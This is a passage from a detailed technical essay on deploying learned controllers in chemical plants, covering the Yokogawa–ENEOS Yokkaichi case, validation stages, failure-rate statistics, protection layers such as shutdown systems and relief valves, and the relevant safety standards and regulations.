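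The accounts differ on whether the same controller ran throughout. In the adoption announcement, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials say that the same control model could stay in use even after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In the customer account, Yokogawa says that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day test. The old version may have remained usable even though the engineers chose to improve it, or the announcement may refer to a later shutdown. Either way, the years in service cover at least two versions. Plant staff were also building another version to keep the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5.

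### What the 40 per cent measures

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa say that the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote to the adoption announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's steam and is certainly not all of the plant's. If holding the level took a quarter of the column's steam, for example, a 40 per cent cut would save 10 per cent of the column's total. Donepudi and colleagues instead describe a cut of about 40 per cent in the controlled column's steam, which could be a much larger saving.

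The announcement gives no tonnages and no indication of whether anyone corrected for differences in weather, raw material or output between the two periods. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer, ENEOS Materials, calculated and approved the figure. ENEOS pays for the steam and had good reason to measure it, but no outside body appears to have checked the calculation. I see little reason to doubt that the controller saves steam, since ENEOS has kept it running for years, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

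### Gas, cooling and coal

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP controllers jointly run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a liquid containing amines, which absorb the acidic gases, and then uses steam to clean the liquid for reuse. The engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator, then gave them control of the unit in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, but Yokogawa was still evaluating the system in detail when it published these figures. The controllers, which Yokogawa calls "AI agents", are trained policies that adjust equipment and do not involve language models.

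Yokogawa has also changed how it builds simulators. Donepudi and colleagues describe a process in which software generates the simulator from two years of the plant's operating records. This saves engineers a lot of work. But two years of normal running contain few examples of dangerous conditions, so the simulator is likely to be least accurate where a mistake would do the most harm.

Outside the chemical industry, Google has used learned controllers to cool its data centres. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, first built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes the software calculated which settings would use the least energy within safety limits, and the local control system checked them before carrying them out. DeepMind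 reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a related system at two other sites.

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic et al., 2018), a peer-reviewed paper from Google, describes a program that learned a model of a server floor from a few hours of cautious experiments, then used it to plan changes in temperature and airflow. The program ran the floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. Its design combines learning with predictive control, so a plant owner doesn't have to choose between the two.

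Zhan and colleagues (2022) developed *DeepThermal* to adjust how boilers in coal-fired power stations burn fuel. They trained it entirely on historical records and a simulator learned from those records, and limited how far the training could go into conditions the records didn't cover. Their paper reports that the system was deployed in four large Chinese plants and improved combustion efficiency. In the trials at a working station, operators made the changes the system recommended, so those results are evidence for its advice but not for closed-loop control. Both papers were peer-reviewed, which adds scrutiny of their methods, but the people who built the systems also measured the results.

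### How common direct control is

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of plants in which a learned controller moves equipment. Only a handful of sites are named publicly, and suppliers' statistics mostly measure something else. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a vice president interviewed by Hydrocarbon Processing, thought many customers would put the share of control points that run automatically at 50 to 70 per cent, but said there were no accurate surveys. Nearly all of that automation is conventional. Van der Bijl (2023), in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, cites unnamed experts who estimate that up to 30 per cent of control loops are in manual mode. If that is right, there is plenty of work for learned controllers to take over, but many of those loops may be in manual because of faults that a better algorithm won't fix, such as a sticking valve or a bad sensor.

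Machine learning is much better established in jobs where a person acts on the result than in closed-loop control. ENEOS uses image analysis to find defects in rubber at Yokkaichi, and many plants use software to predict when a pump or compressor will need maintenance. Gopalakrishnan says that suppliers concentrated on such advisory tools until a couple of years ago and are now moving into closed-loop control, but he acknowledges that customers are hesitant. A wrong valve movement is more serious than a false maintenance warning, which wastes a few hours of a technician's time, because it changes the process immediately.

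Direct control by AI is becoming easier to buy. In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling FKDPP for small controllers that plants install beside individual machines (Yokogawa, 2023). On 19 November 2026, it began selling a new version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI control as a standard function (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Plants that buy the new version will have the function even if they never switch it on, so we won't be able to tell from CENTUM sales how many plants use it.

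Language models now advise control-room operators. In May, the American automation company Emerson (2026) launched AVA, a platform with four advisers that support operating decisions. In July 2026, it announced additional agents for power stations and waterworks. One ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds go off together, and another diagnoses why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled and recommends a remedy. Emerson says operators always retain command. In December 2026, it announced features that let engineers question simulation software and prepare refinery plans in ordinary language.

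None of these products gives a language model direct control of equipment, and there doesn't appear to be a public case of one moving valves in a working plant. A model can still affect the plant through its operators. An operator facing 300 alarms may read only the model's summary, and may open the wrong valve if the summary leaves out the alarm that matters.

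## Showing that a learned controller is reliable enough

Engineers at Yokkaichi moved in stages from a simulator to direct control of the valves, and the same approach can help any plant owner judge a learned controller. Each stage is closer to real operation than the last, but mistakes also have worse consequences, so the owner should decide in advance which results would halt the project.

### Tests in a simulator

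A simulator can test a controller on thousands of upsets that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. Since 1993 researchers have shared a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, which shuts down if its reactor reaches a gauge pressure of 3,000 kilopascals or a temperature of 175°C. A tester can count how often a controller causes a shutdown. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses this plant for a benchmark of thirteen scenarios. None includes a faulty sensor or valve, so passing all thirteen wouldn't show how a controller responds to a stuck thermometer.

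The results also depend on how the tester scores a run. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score for a simulated reactor gives more weight to later readings. With the published settings, an error halfway through a run counts about 8 per cent as much as the same error at the end. That suits a controller meant to hold a reactor steady, but a high score is little evidence of how the controller performs in the first minutes after a disturbance.

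Engineers usually fit a simulator to records of normal operation, and more than one explanation may fit those records. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) gives an example from a methanol distillation column. If the column is cooler than the simulator predicts, the steam meter may be reading too high, or the column may be losing more heat to the air than the simulator assumes. Engineers can make the simulator match the records by adjusting either the steam flow or the heat loss.

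Suppose 72 kilowatts of heat are unaccounted for (the figures are invented). In one version of the simulator, the column loses 60 kilowatts to the air and the meter reads 12 too high. In the other, the meter is right and the column loses all 72. Both versions give the same total in dry weather, so dry-weather records can't show which is right. But if rain triples the loss to the air, the unaccounted-for heat rises to 192 kilowatts in the first version and 216 in the second.

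A more accurate model isn't necessarily more useful for control. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained two neural networks on the same records from a simulated polymer reactor. Each predicted how far the reactor would be from its targets after a given move. The average error was 0.47 for one network and 2.20 for the other, yet the less accurate network was better at correcting a controller's moves. The two networks often implied opposite changes to the coolant temperature.

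Testers should vary every quantity in the simulator that the engineers are unsure of, such as heat loss, delays and sensor noise. The project should stop if the controller fails in any version of the simulator that is consistent with the plant's records. It should also stop if the simulator can't reproduce a past upset that the engineers held back when fitting it.

### The gap between simulator and equipment

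Kubosawa and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and real operation on a column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. They trained a program on simulated data to estimate the purity of the feed from readings such as temperature and flow. Its mean squared error was 83 in simulation and 299 on one day of real operation. A controller that relied on its estimates that day would have adjusted the column for the wrong feed. Two other programs, which kept adjusting a running simulator until it matched the plant, had errors of about 4 and 2 on the same day. One day is little evidence, and these programs only estimated purity and did not control the column.

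Delays and noisy measurements also cause trouble. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports on a learned controller for plasma rotation in a fusion device. The controller tracked its targets well in simulation, but on the real machine it followed them and settled some distance away. The simulator had used smoother measurements than the real machine produced and left out the lag between a command and its effect.

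*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes laboratory tests in which a controller trained on an accurate model coped with disturbances and small errors in the model. A controller trained on a poor model performed well in simulation but failed on the equipment, so testing in simulation couldn't show that the model was poor.

Training on the real machine can help. On all but one test signal in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a controller trained this way followed the required force more closely than one trained only in simulation. The two performed about equally on the remaining signal. Such training is practical for a single actuator, but learning by trial and error is too dangerous on a reactor that might explode.

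It is sometimes hard to tell from published results how much a controller's performance changed between simulation and real use. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a learned controller for cooling a building. In simulation, it matched an ideal predictive controller on temperature but used 29 per cent more energy. Over two months in the building, it controlled temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. The second result doesn't show that the learned controller performed better in the building than in simulation, because it was compared with a different controller. An owner should use the same comparison controller at every stage of testing.

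### Limits that hold only on average

Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach a controller to break a safety limit if doing so raises its score. Constrained reinforcement learning also adds up penalties for unsafe states, and training looks for a policy that keeps the expected total below a set amount. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that this isn't enough for most plants, which need the limit to hold at every moment.

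For example, a rule might allow a reactor to exceed its maximum temperature for an average of one minute a day. One controller exceeds it for a minute every day. Another stays within the limit for 99 days and then exceeds it for 100 minutes on the hundredth. Both satisfy the rule, but the second might destroy the reactor.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of controller on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated papermaking line. The table gives the share of controllers that failed after the tester put them into simulated service, averaged over the two processes.

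| Controller | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| PID | 22.3% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% |
| Robust model predictive control, which allows for errors in its model | 11.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.4% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, a form of constrained reinforcement learning | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with learned recovery zones | 10.6% |
| Learned controllers that passed the paper's approval test | 4.4% |

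Plain reinforcement learning did worse than PID. Adding safety constraints to reinforcement learning cut its failures by more than half, but only to about the level of robust predictive control, a conventional method.

The approval test searches the simulator for conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It then approves or rejects the controller or, if it can't decide, hands control to a conventional one. It reached a decision in about 89 per cent of cases. Its failure rate rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent.

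In these percentages, a failure means a low combined score for broken limits, bad worst cases and slow recovery, so they do not measure the chance of an accident. On the papermaking line, the limits concern the weight and moisture of the paper. The figures come from a single study, and every run was simulated.

Learning can also supplement a conventional method. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), a learned addition helped a predictive controller follow changing targets in a simulated reactor more closely than it did alone. But both versions received complete, noise-free measurements and knew the future targets, and few plants have either.

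### Replaying old records

At the next stage, engineers feed past sensor readings to the controller and compare its proposed moves with what operators did. This can expose serious faults, such as a proposal to add steam while the column was overheating. But if the controller proposes a different move, the records can't show what that move would have done, because the later readings reflect the operator's move.

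Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to past runs that resemble what the new controller would have done. The estimate is the average, over all recorded runs, of

score of the run × Π (probability that the new controller makes the move ÷ probability that the old one made it),

where Π means multiplying together the ratios for every move in the run.

Suppose that in a certain situation operators opened a valve by 5 points 80 per cent of the time and by 10 points the other 20 per cent, and the new controller always chooses 10. The estimate then ignores the records of 5-point openings and counts each record of a 10-point opening five times. At one decision every 15 minutes, ten such decisions take two and a half hours, and only about one run in ten million (0.2¹⁰) would match the controller's choices throughout.

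Records from an automatic controller are even less useful. As Bloor and colleagues explain, such a controller usually makes the same move whenever it gets the same readings, so the weight is zero wherever the new controller disagrees. Human operators vary their moves more, but often for reasons that the sensors don't record, such as a phone call from another part of the plant. The method also assumes that the equipment hasn't changed since the records were made.

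Learning from records has the same problem. The program has to estimate the value of moves that nobody tried, and it then picks the move with the highest estimate, which is often just the most exaggerated one. Durkin and colleagues used a method that avoids this by evaluating only moves that appear in the records. Their records came from PI controllers, which are PID controllers without the derivative term, running with randomly chosen settings. On a scale where the worst of these runs scored 0 and the best 100, the PI controllers averaged 44.5 and the learned controller 92.

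The learned controller did far better than a typical randomly tuned controller, but on average slightly worse than the best randomly tuned one. The study doesn't show that it would beat a controller that an engineer had tuned carefully. Another program, which only imitated the records, averaged 39.5. With a correction added to its moves, it kept the reactor within safe bounds in every run of one task. But that task carries less risk of a runaway reaction than the others because it lowers the temperature.

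Engineers should retrain the controller if nobody can explain a move it proposes, as at Yokkaichi, or if the move would have broken a limit. They should also count how often the controller proposes moves with few precedents in the records, because replaying the records provides almost no evidence about those moves.

### From advice to full control

When the controller only advises, it works with live sensors, including their noise and gaps, and an operator decides what to do. This shows whether its suggestions make sense in current conditions. But if the 5 per cent of suggestions that operators reject are the dangerous ones, a smooth six months may be due more to the operators than to the controller. The owner should therefore record every rejected suggestion and the reason for it.

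A trial in which the controller only advises operators also can't fully test the feedback between the controller and the process. A controller that slightly overcorrects every minute may set off a growing oscillation, which won't appear while a person enters a new setting every 15 minutes. The project should not go further if a rejected suggestion would have caused harm and nobody has found out why the controller made it, or if operators have begun to accept suggestions without reading them.

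The owner can test how the controller responds to feedback by letting it move a valve between, say, 45 and 55 per cent open while an engineer watches the valve's position as closely as the product. If the controller keeps pushing the valve to the 55 per cent limit, the plant may be running well only because of that limit, and the owner shouldn't raise it until someone knows why the controller keeps reaching it. The owner should also stop the test if oscillation appears.

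A trial under full control extends testing to nights, weekends and changes in weather and raw material, but it tests rare upsets only by chance. If an upset happens once a year on average, a 35-day test has a 91 per cent chance of missing it. Operators should take over after any unexplained breach of a limit, and the controller should go back to giving advice until engineers find the cause.

### What failure-free hours can support

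Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually quote the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which they call the 95 per cent upper bound:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

The 35-day test at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so by the rule of three it supports a claim, at 95% confidence, of fewer than one failure in 280 hours, or about 12 days. A controller that failed every 12 days on average would still have a one in twenty chance of completing the test without a failure.

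| Failure-free running | Hours | Supports a claim of fewer than one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 280 hours (12 days) |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 2,920 hours (4 months) |
| 4 years | 35,040 | 11,680 hours (16 months) |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |

The four-year row doesn't apply directly to Yokkaichi, where there have been shutdowns and at least two versions of the controller. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the owner would then need about 474,000 hours, or 54 years, to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours.

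Ten identical columns could collect 300,000 hours in under three and a half years. But the calculation assumes that the columns fail independently. If all ten use the same controller and it has a flaw that only shows in severe frost, they may all fail on the same night. The calculation also assumes constant conditions, so a test run only in January and February can't show how reliable the controller is in summer.

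The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Yokkaichi test, a failure was a manual takeover or product outside its specification. Fewer than one such event in 280 hours may be acceptable for a new controller. But the test by itself can only show that explosions are also rarer than one in 280 hours, and nobody would accept that as a safety limit.

The rule also applies to events. If a controller handles 300 independent upsets without a failure, the owner can claim that it fails in fewer than one upset in 100. A simulator can generate 300 upsets quickly, but the claim then holds only for the simulator.

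Narrower claims need less evidence. If the level stayed within 5 points of its target in all 840 hours, the owner could claim that it strays further in fewer than 0.4 per cent of hours, given the weather and raw material in the test. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and so provide less evidence than 840 independent ones.

Analysing the design can cover dangers too rare to test. In the example of the half-full tank, suppose that fixed limits let the controller open the valve at most 10 points beyond normal, which raises the level by one point a minute. The tank then takes at least 50 minutes to overflow, and an alarm at 80 per cent leaves an operator at least 20 minutes to act. This is true whatever the controller commands, including untested commands. It depends on the valve responding correctly, the alarm working and the outflow not falling,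 but engineers have long experience of estimating how often such things go wrong.

### When the plant or the model changes

All this evidence describes one version of a controller in one state of the plant. Lee and colleagues note that in traditional engineering, the argument for a system's safety largely stands until the next design change or certification. But a chemical plant also changes without being redesigned, as deposits build up in heat exchangers and valves begin to stick. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes this problem in particle accelerators, where temperature changes, radiation damage and mechanical settling slowly alter the machine while the simulator stays the same.

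Drift often shows first in the adjustments the controller makes. If a steam valve averaged 40 per cent open last winter and averages 46 per cent this winter, with the same feed and output, something has changed, even if the product still meets its specification. Other signs are slow oscillations, more frequent takeovers by operators, and readings outside the range of the training data.

A faulty sensor is harder to notice. If a level sensor reads 4 points too high, the controller will hold the reading at 50 per cent while the tank is really at 46, and the performance log will look excellent. Only a second instrument or a manual check will reveal the error.

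The owner should decide in advance which changes call for new tests. The table gives a reasonable minimum.

| Change | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or fouled equipment | The same valve movement has less effect | Refit the simulator and repeat its tests; return to advice if the plant is now outside the tested range |
| New feedstock | Laboratory samples differ from those in the records | Test it in the simulator first, then return to advice |
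| Faulty sensor | It disagrees with a second instrument or a laboratory sample | Switch to conventional control, repair the sensor and remove its bad readings from the training data |
| Retrained model | The engineers know, because they made the change | Repeat every stage and restart the count of failure-free hours |

Retraining can make a model more accurate. When Kubosawa and colleagues added real plant data to the simulated data for one of their programs, its squared error on the test day was 2.3, compared with 4.0 without the plant data. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, regularly recalibrating the approval test cut the failure rate under the 30 per cent change in conditions from 19.4 to 9.2 per cent, still about twice the rate under the original conditions.

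But frequent retraining leaves little time to gather evidence about any one version. A controller retrained every month runs for about 730 hours between changes, so each version's operating record can at best support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 240 hours. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that regulated acidity in open algae tanks and was retrained daily. By the same rule, a day without failures supports only a claim of fewer than one failure in eight hours.

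Owners can reuse some of the evidence from an earlier version if they limit how much each update may change the controller's moves. They can also run the new version alongside the old one on the same live readings, with only the old one controlling the plant, and examine every case in which the two disagree.

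## Protecting a plant when its controller is wrong

Two versions of a controller can agree and both be wrong, so chemical engineers design a plant on the assumption that its controller will sometimes make a dangerous move. They did this with PID controllers long before anyone trained a controller on data.

### From a bad move to an accident

Take a distillation column that steam heats and that normally runs at a pressure of 4 bar (all the figures for this column are invented). Too much steam boils the liquid too fast, and the pressure climbs. Several layers of protection stand between that mistake and a burst column:

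1. The ordinary controller adjusts the steam valve to hold the pressure near 4 bar.
2. At 5 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator cuts the steam by hand.
3. At 6 bar a shutdown system closes a second valve in the steam pipe. It has its own pressure sensor and its own small computer, and it has no other job.
4. At 7 bar, the most that the column's designers allowed for, a relief valve opens and lets vapour out to a flare. A spring holds it shut until the pressure pushes it open, so it needs no electricity or software.

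A learned controller replaces only the first layer. If it opens the steam valve too far and the other layers work, the owner loses a few hours of production.

The other layers protect only against the kinds of mistake that engineers planned for. Suppose the pressure keeps rising at the same rate for six minutes after the steam stops, because the liquid is still hot. If it is rising by 0.1 bar a minute, a shutdown at 6 bar lets it reach 6.6 bar. A learned controller might open the steam valve further than any operator did, making the pressure rise by 0.2 bar a minute. The pressure then reaches 7.2 bar, and the relief valve has to open even though the shutdown system worked as designed. The relief valve must also be big enough for all the vapour the column can produce, so engineers should recalculate its size if the new controller can open more steam valves than the old one.

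### How good the shutdown system has to be

Each occasion on which the shutdown system has to act is called a demand. Leaving out the operator and the relief valve for simplicity,

accidents a year = demands a year × probability that the shutdown system fails on a demand.

If a conventional controller places 0.1 dangerous demands a year on the shutdown system, and that system fails once in 100 demands, the plant will average 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. If a learned controller causes 0.5 demands a year, the average rises to 0.005 accidents a year, or one every 200 years. To bring the risk back to its original level, the shutdown system must fail no more than once in 500 demands (0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002).

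Engineers grade shutdown systems by safety integrity level. The general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four levels for systems that have to act no more than once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing on a demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
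| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The original shutdown system is at the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and the learned controller needs a shutdown system well inside level 2. A higher level requires stricter design and checking as well as a lower probability of failure.

An owner can often reduce the fraction of time a shutdown system is out of action by testing it more often. A fault in the system may stay hidden until the next test, which on average is half the test interval away. A system that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and is tested once a year is therefore out of action for about 0.02 × ½ = 0.01 of the time. Testing it every ten weeks reduces this to about 0.002. But each test takes labour, and may require stopping the column or running it for an hour without the protection.

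The demand rate is harder to establish. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, forbids owners to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. The example's rate of 0.1 is therefore close to the lowest that anyone may claim. There is much less evidence for a new learned controller. By the rule of three, a year without a demand supports only the claim that the rate is no more than about three demands a year. An owner who relied on that evidence alone would need a shutdown system that failed only once in 3,000 demands, which is level 3.

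### What the layers share

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the controller and the shutdown system fail independently. Suppose that, to save money, the owner connects both to one pressure sensor, which sticks once in 20 years. When it sticks at 3.9 bar, the controller adds steam and the shutdown system receives no sign that anything is wrong. That fault alone adds 0.05 accidents a year, 50 times the original risk, however good the controller is.

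| What the two layers share | How both can fail at once |
|---|---|
| A sensor | It sticks at a normal reading while the pressure climbs |
| Software or a computer | One programming error or crash stops the controller and the shutdown system together |
| A power supply | A power cut disables both, unless the shutdown valve closes by itself when the power fails |
| A steam valve | It jams open, so neither system can close it |
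| A maintenance crew | The same person sets both sensors wrongly on the same afternoon |

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the control room's screen showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in. The alarms used the same gauge, so they never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock needed to keep its test lever in the working position. The depot's controls were conventional, but a learned controller that relied on the stuck gauge would have failed in the same way. A program that compared the level with the flow into the tank might have detected the discrepancy, which is one way machine learning could make a plant safer.

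Adding a second, identical shutdown system helps less than it seems to, because some faults can disable both. If faults strike the two independently, both will be out of action on about one demand in 7,500. If one fault in ten disables both at once, the figure is about one in 900. If one in five does, it is about one in 480, and the pair no longer meets the target of one in 500.

### Limits on the controller's moves

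Owners can also reduce the number of demands on the safety system by restricting the learned controller. The simplest way is to clip its outputs, which owners can rely on without understanding the learned model. For example, ordinary software between the controller and the steam valve might keep the valve between 30 and 60 per cent open and let it move by at most 2 percentage points a minute, whatever the controller commands.

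A fixed limit can still be wrong for the conditions. A steam valve at 60 per cent may be safe while the cooling water is running normally and dangerous when the flow has dropped by half. Small moves also add up, so at 2 percentage points a minute the valve goes from 40 to 60 per cent in ten minutes. When the pressure is climbing, the valve may need to close below 30 per cent, which the lower limit would prevent. The operator and the shutdown system must therefore be able to move the valve past the controller's limits.

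Clipping also changes the controller's behaviour. A controller trained in a simulator without the limits may have learned to open the valve fully and close it soon afterwards, as the one on Yokogawa's water tanks did. That timing is wrong when the opening is clipped. Engineers should train and test the controller with the same limits it will have in the plant.

### Overriding an unsafe move

A more flexible protection is a program that predicts the effect of each proposed move with a simple model of the column and replaces an unsafe move with the nearest safe one. It can allow a 60 per cent valve opening on one day and block it on another.

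The program has to act early because the column responds slowly. If *p* is the pressure, *r* the rate at which it is rising and *d* the delay before a cut in steam takes effect, the program must step in when

*p* + *r* × *d* = 6 bar.

If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute and the delay is six minutes, the program has to act at 5.4 bar. A program that checked only the current pressure and waited until 5.8 bar would let it reach 6.4 bar, so each of its overrides would be correct but too late to prevent a shutdown.

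The delay can also change. If deposits in the heating equipment lengthen it to 12 minutes, the program should act at 4.8 bar. If it still acts at 5.4 bar, the pressure will peak at 6.6 bar. Similarly, if the shutdown system still trips at 6 bar, the pressure could reach 7.2 bar. The owner has to measure the delay from time to time and update both settings.

The override program usually reads the same sensors as the controller, so a bad reading can affect both. Suppose that of the 0.5 demands a year, 0.4 come from bad moves and 0.1 from bad sensor readings. A program that stops nine in ten of the bad moves leaves 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 demands a year, and with the original shutdown system the risk is 0.0014 accidents a year. Even a perfect override would leave the 0.1 from bad readings. Under IEC 61511, owners can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection inside the ordinary control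 system.

Engineers should log each time the override steps in. If it does so 40 times a day, it is running the column, and any gap in its simple model will matter. Training can cause such frequent overrides. If the override is active during training and triggering it carries no penalty, training does not teach the controller to avoid the blocked moves.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The plant can also switch off the learned controller and use a simple one with a long operating record to control the valves. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called the simplex architecture, in 2001. The switch might happen when two sensors disagree, when readings leave the range of the training data, when overrides become frequent or when the learned controller's computer stops responding.

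CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine government agencies from seven countries issued jointly, advises owners to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to set the thresholds for reverting in advance.

The simple controller can only recover a column from conditions it can still handle, so the switch has to come early, for the same reason that an override must act early. A learned controller may also save steam by running closer to a limit than the old controller did. The simple controller would then take over in conditions where nobody has seen it work, so engineers should rehearse the switch from those conditions.

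Switching between controllers is itself risky. If a PID controller's integral term has been adding up errors for a week while another controller moved the valve, the total may be so large that the valve jumps when the PID controller takes over. Engineers usually prevent this by continually adjusting the idle controller's total so that its output matches the valve's actual position.

Some plants, such as Yokkaichi, have no simple controller to switch to. If staff there turn the learned controller off, operators have to go back to adjusting the valves by hand.

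### Operators who have lost practice

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If a learned controller fails once every two years and five crews share the work, each crew will face a failure about once every ten years. An operator who joined after the controller went into service might never have run the column by hand for a full shift, and would probably first have to do so when something else had already gone wrong.

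The owner can schedule practice in running the column by hand. If each of five crews did this for one shift every three months, it would take up 20 of the year's 1,095 eight-hour shifts, or about 2 per cent. Practice on a simulator costs less and can include emergencies, though trainees also learn whatever the simulator gets wrong about the column. The agencies also suggest training operators to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own eyes and ears.

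According to the guidance, AI can raise false alarms, which may distract operators or lead to needless shutdowns. Owners sometimes assume in their risk calculations that an operator will stop nine in ten dangerous upsets. That assumption is hard to justify if the operator has not run the column by hand for years or already has a screen full of alarms.

### Attackers

A plant's protection also has to withstand deliberate attack. In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached the computers that run its shutdown system, and installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could reprogram them. The software caused a fault, the shutdown system stopped the plant as it should, and the investigation uncovered the attack. The shutdown computers were separate from the ordinary controls, but the attackers could reach both.

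Adding AI to a plant often creates new network connections, for example to a supplier's cloud service. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant. This works for a program that predicts when a pump will need repair. But a controller that moves valves has to send commands to the plant, so this arrangement can't protect against its errors. The controller should run inside the plant, on a network that isn't connected to the shutdown system.

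The guidance tells buyers to ask suppliers where their models run, whether the product works without a constant internet connection and whether operators can turn its AI features off. The last question matters to owners of Yokogawa's new CENTUM system because it includes AI control as a standard function. The agencies also want AI systems to have their own identity in the plant's logs, so investigators can tell an AI's command from a person's.

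### What the standards and official guidance ask

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require owners to work out how much risk reduction a process needs, assign it to the protection layers and show that the layers are independent enough. Their second editions date from 2010 and 2016, before learned controllers reached chemical plants. The software tables in IEC 61508 mention artificial intelligence only as a means of correcting faults, and recommend against it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Standards committees have been working on a new edition of IEC 61508, so an owner starting a project should check which edition applies.

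Both standards allow an owner to use a learned controller as the first layer, but the owner must count the demands it causes and keep the shutdown system separate from it. A learned program inside the shutdown system is much harder to justify, because these standards rely on tracing each requirement to the code, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes the risks and available methods for using AI inside a safety function, protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, and using AI to design safety functions. The column is an example of the second case. The document is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements.

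Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which became a formal project in May 2024, will contain the requirements, and the second part will give guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

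The agencies' guidance, dated 3 December 2025, is voluntary. It advises owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. According to the guidance, language models are almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions. The advice about active control, if read strictly, would discourage what ENEOS does at Yokkaichi, where nobody approves each valve movement. But the guidance also accepts safety thresholds and readings from other sensors as ways to bring a person in when needed, so a controller with those safeguards could meet it.

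### Europe's machinery rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers equipment with moving parts, such as presses, robots and compressors, but a distillation column falls mainly under Europe's rules on pressure equipment.

The regulation singles out safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a camera system that has learned to recognise a hand under a press and stop the machine. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess such components before they go on sale. A controller that only saves energy is not in this category if something else provides the safety function.

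The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells product certification, argues that the term includes frozen models, which stop learning before they go into service, because their behaviour also came from training. If so, nearly every learned safety component would need an outside assessment. The regulation's wording better fits a narrower reading that excludes frozen models. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model doesn't evolve. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a dispute will probably still have its frozen models assessed.

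Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and space and be correctable at any time. They must also record data on their safety decisions, which the manufacturer or user keeps for one year. Control systems in general must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks and prevent any changes to their settings, including those that result from learning, that could create a hazard. A machine that learns in service is therefore lawful only if someone can show in advance that its learning will stay within safe bounds.

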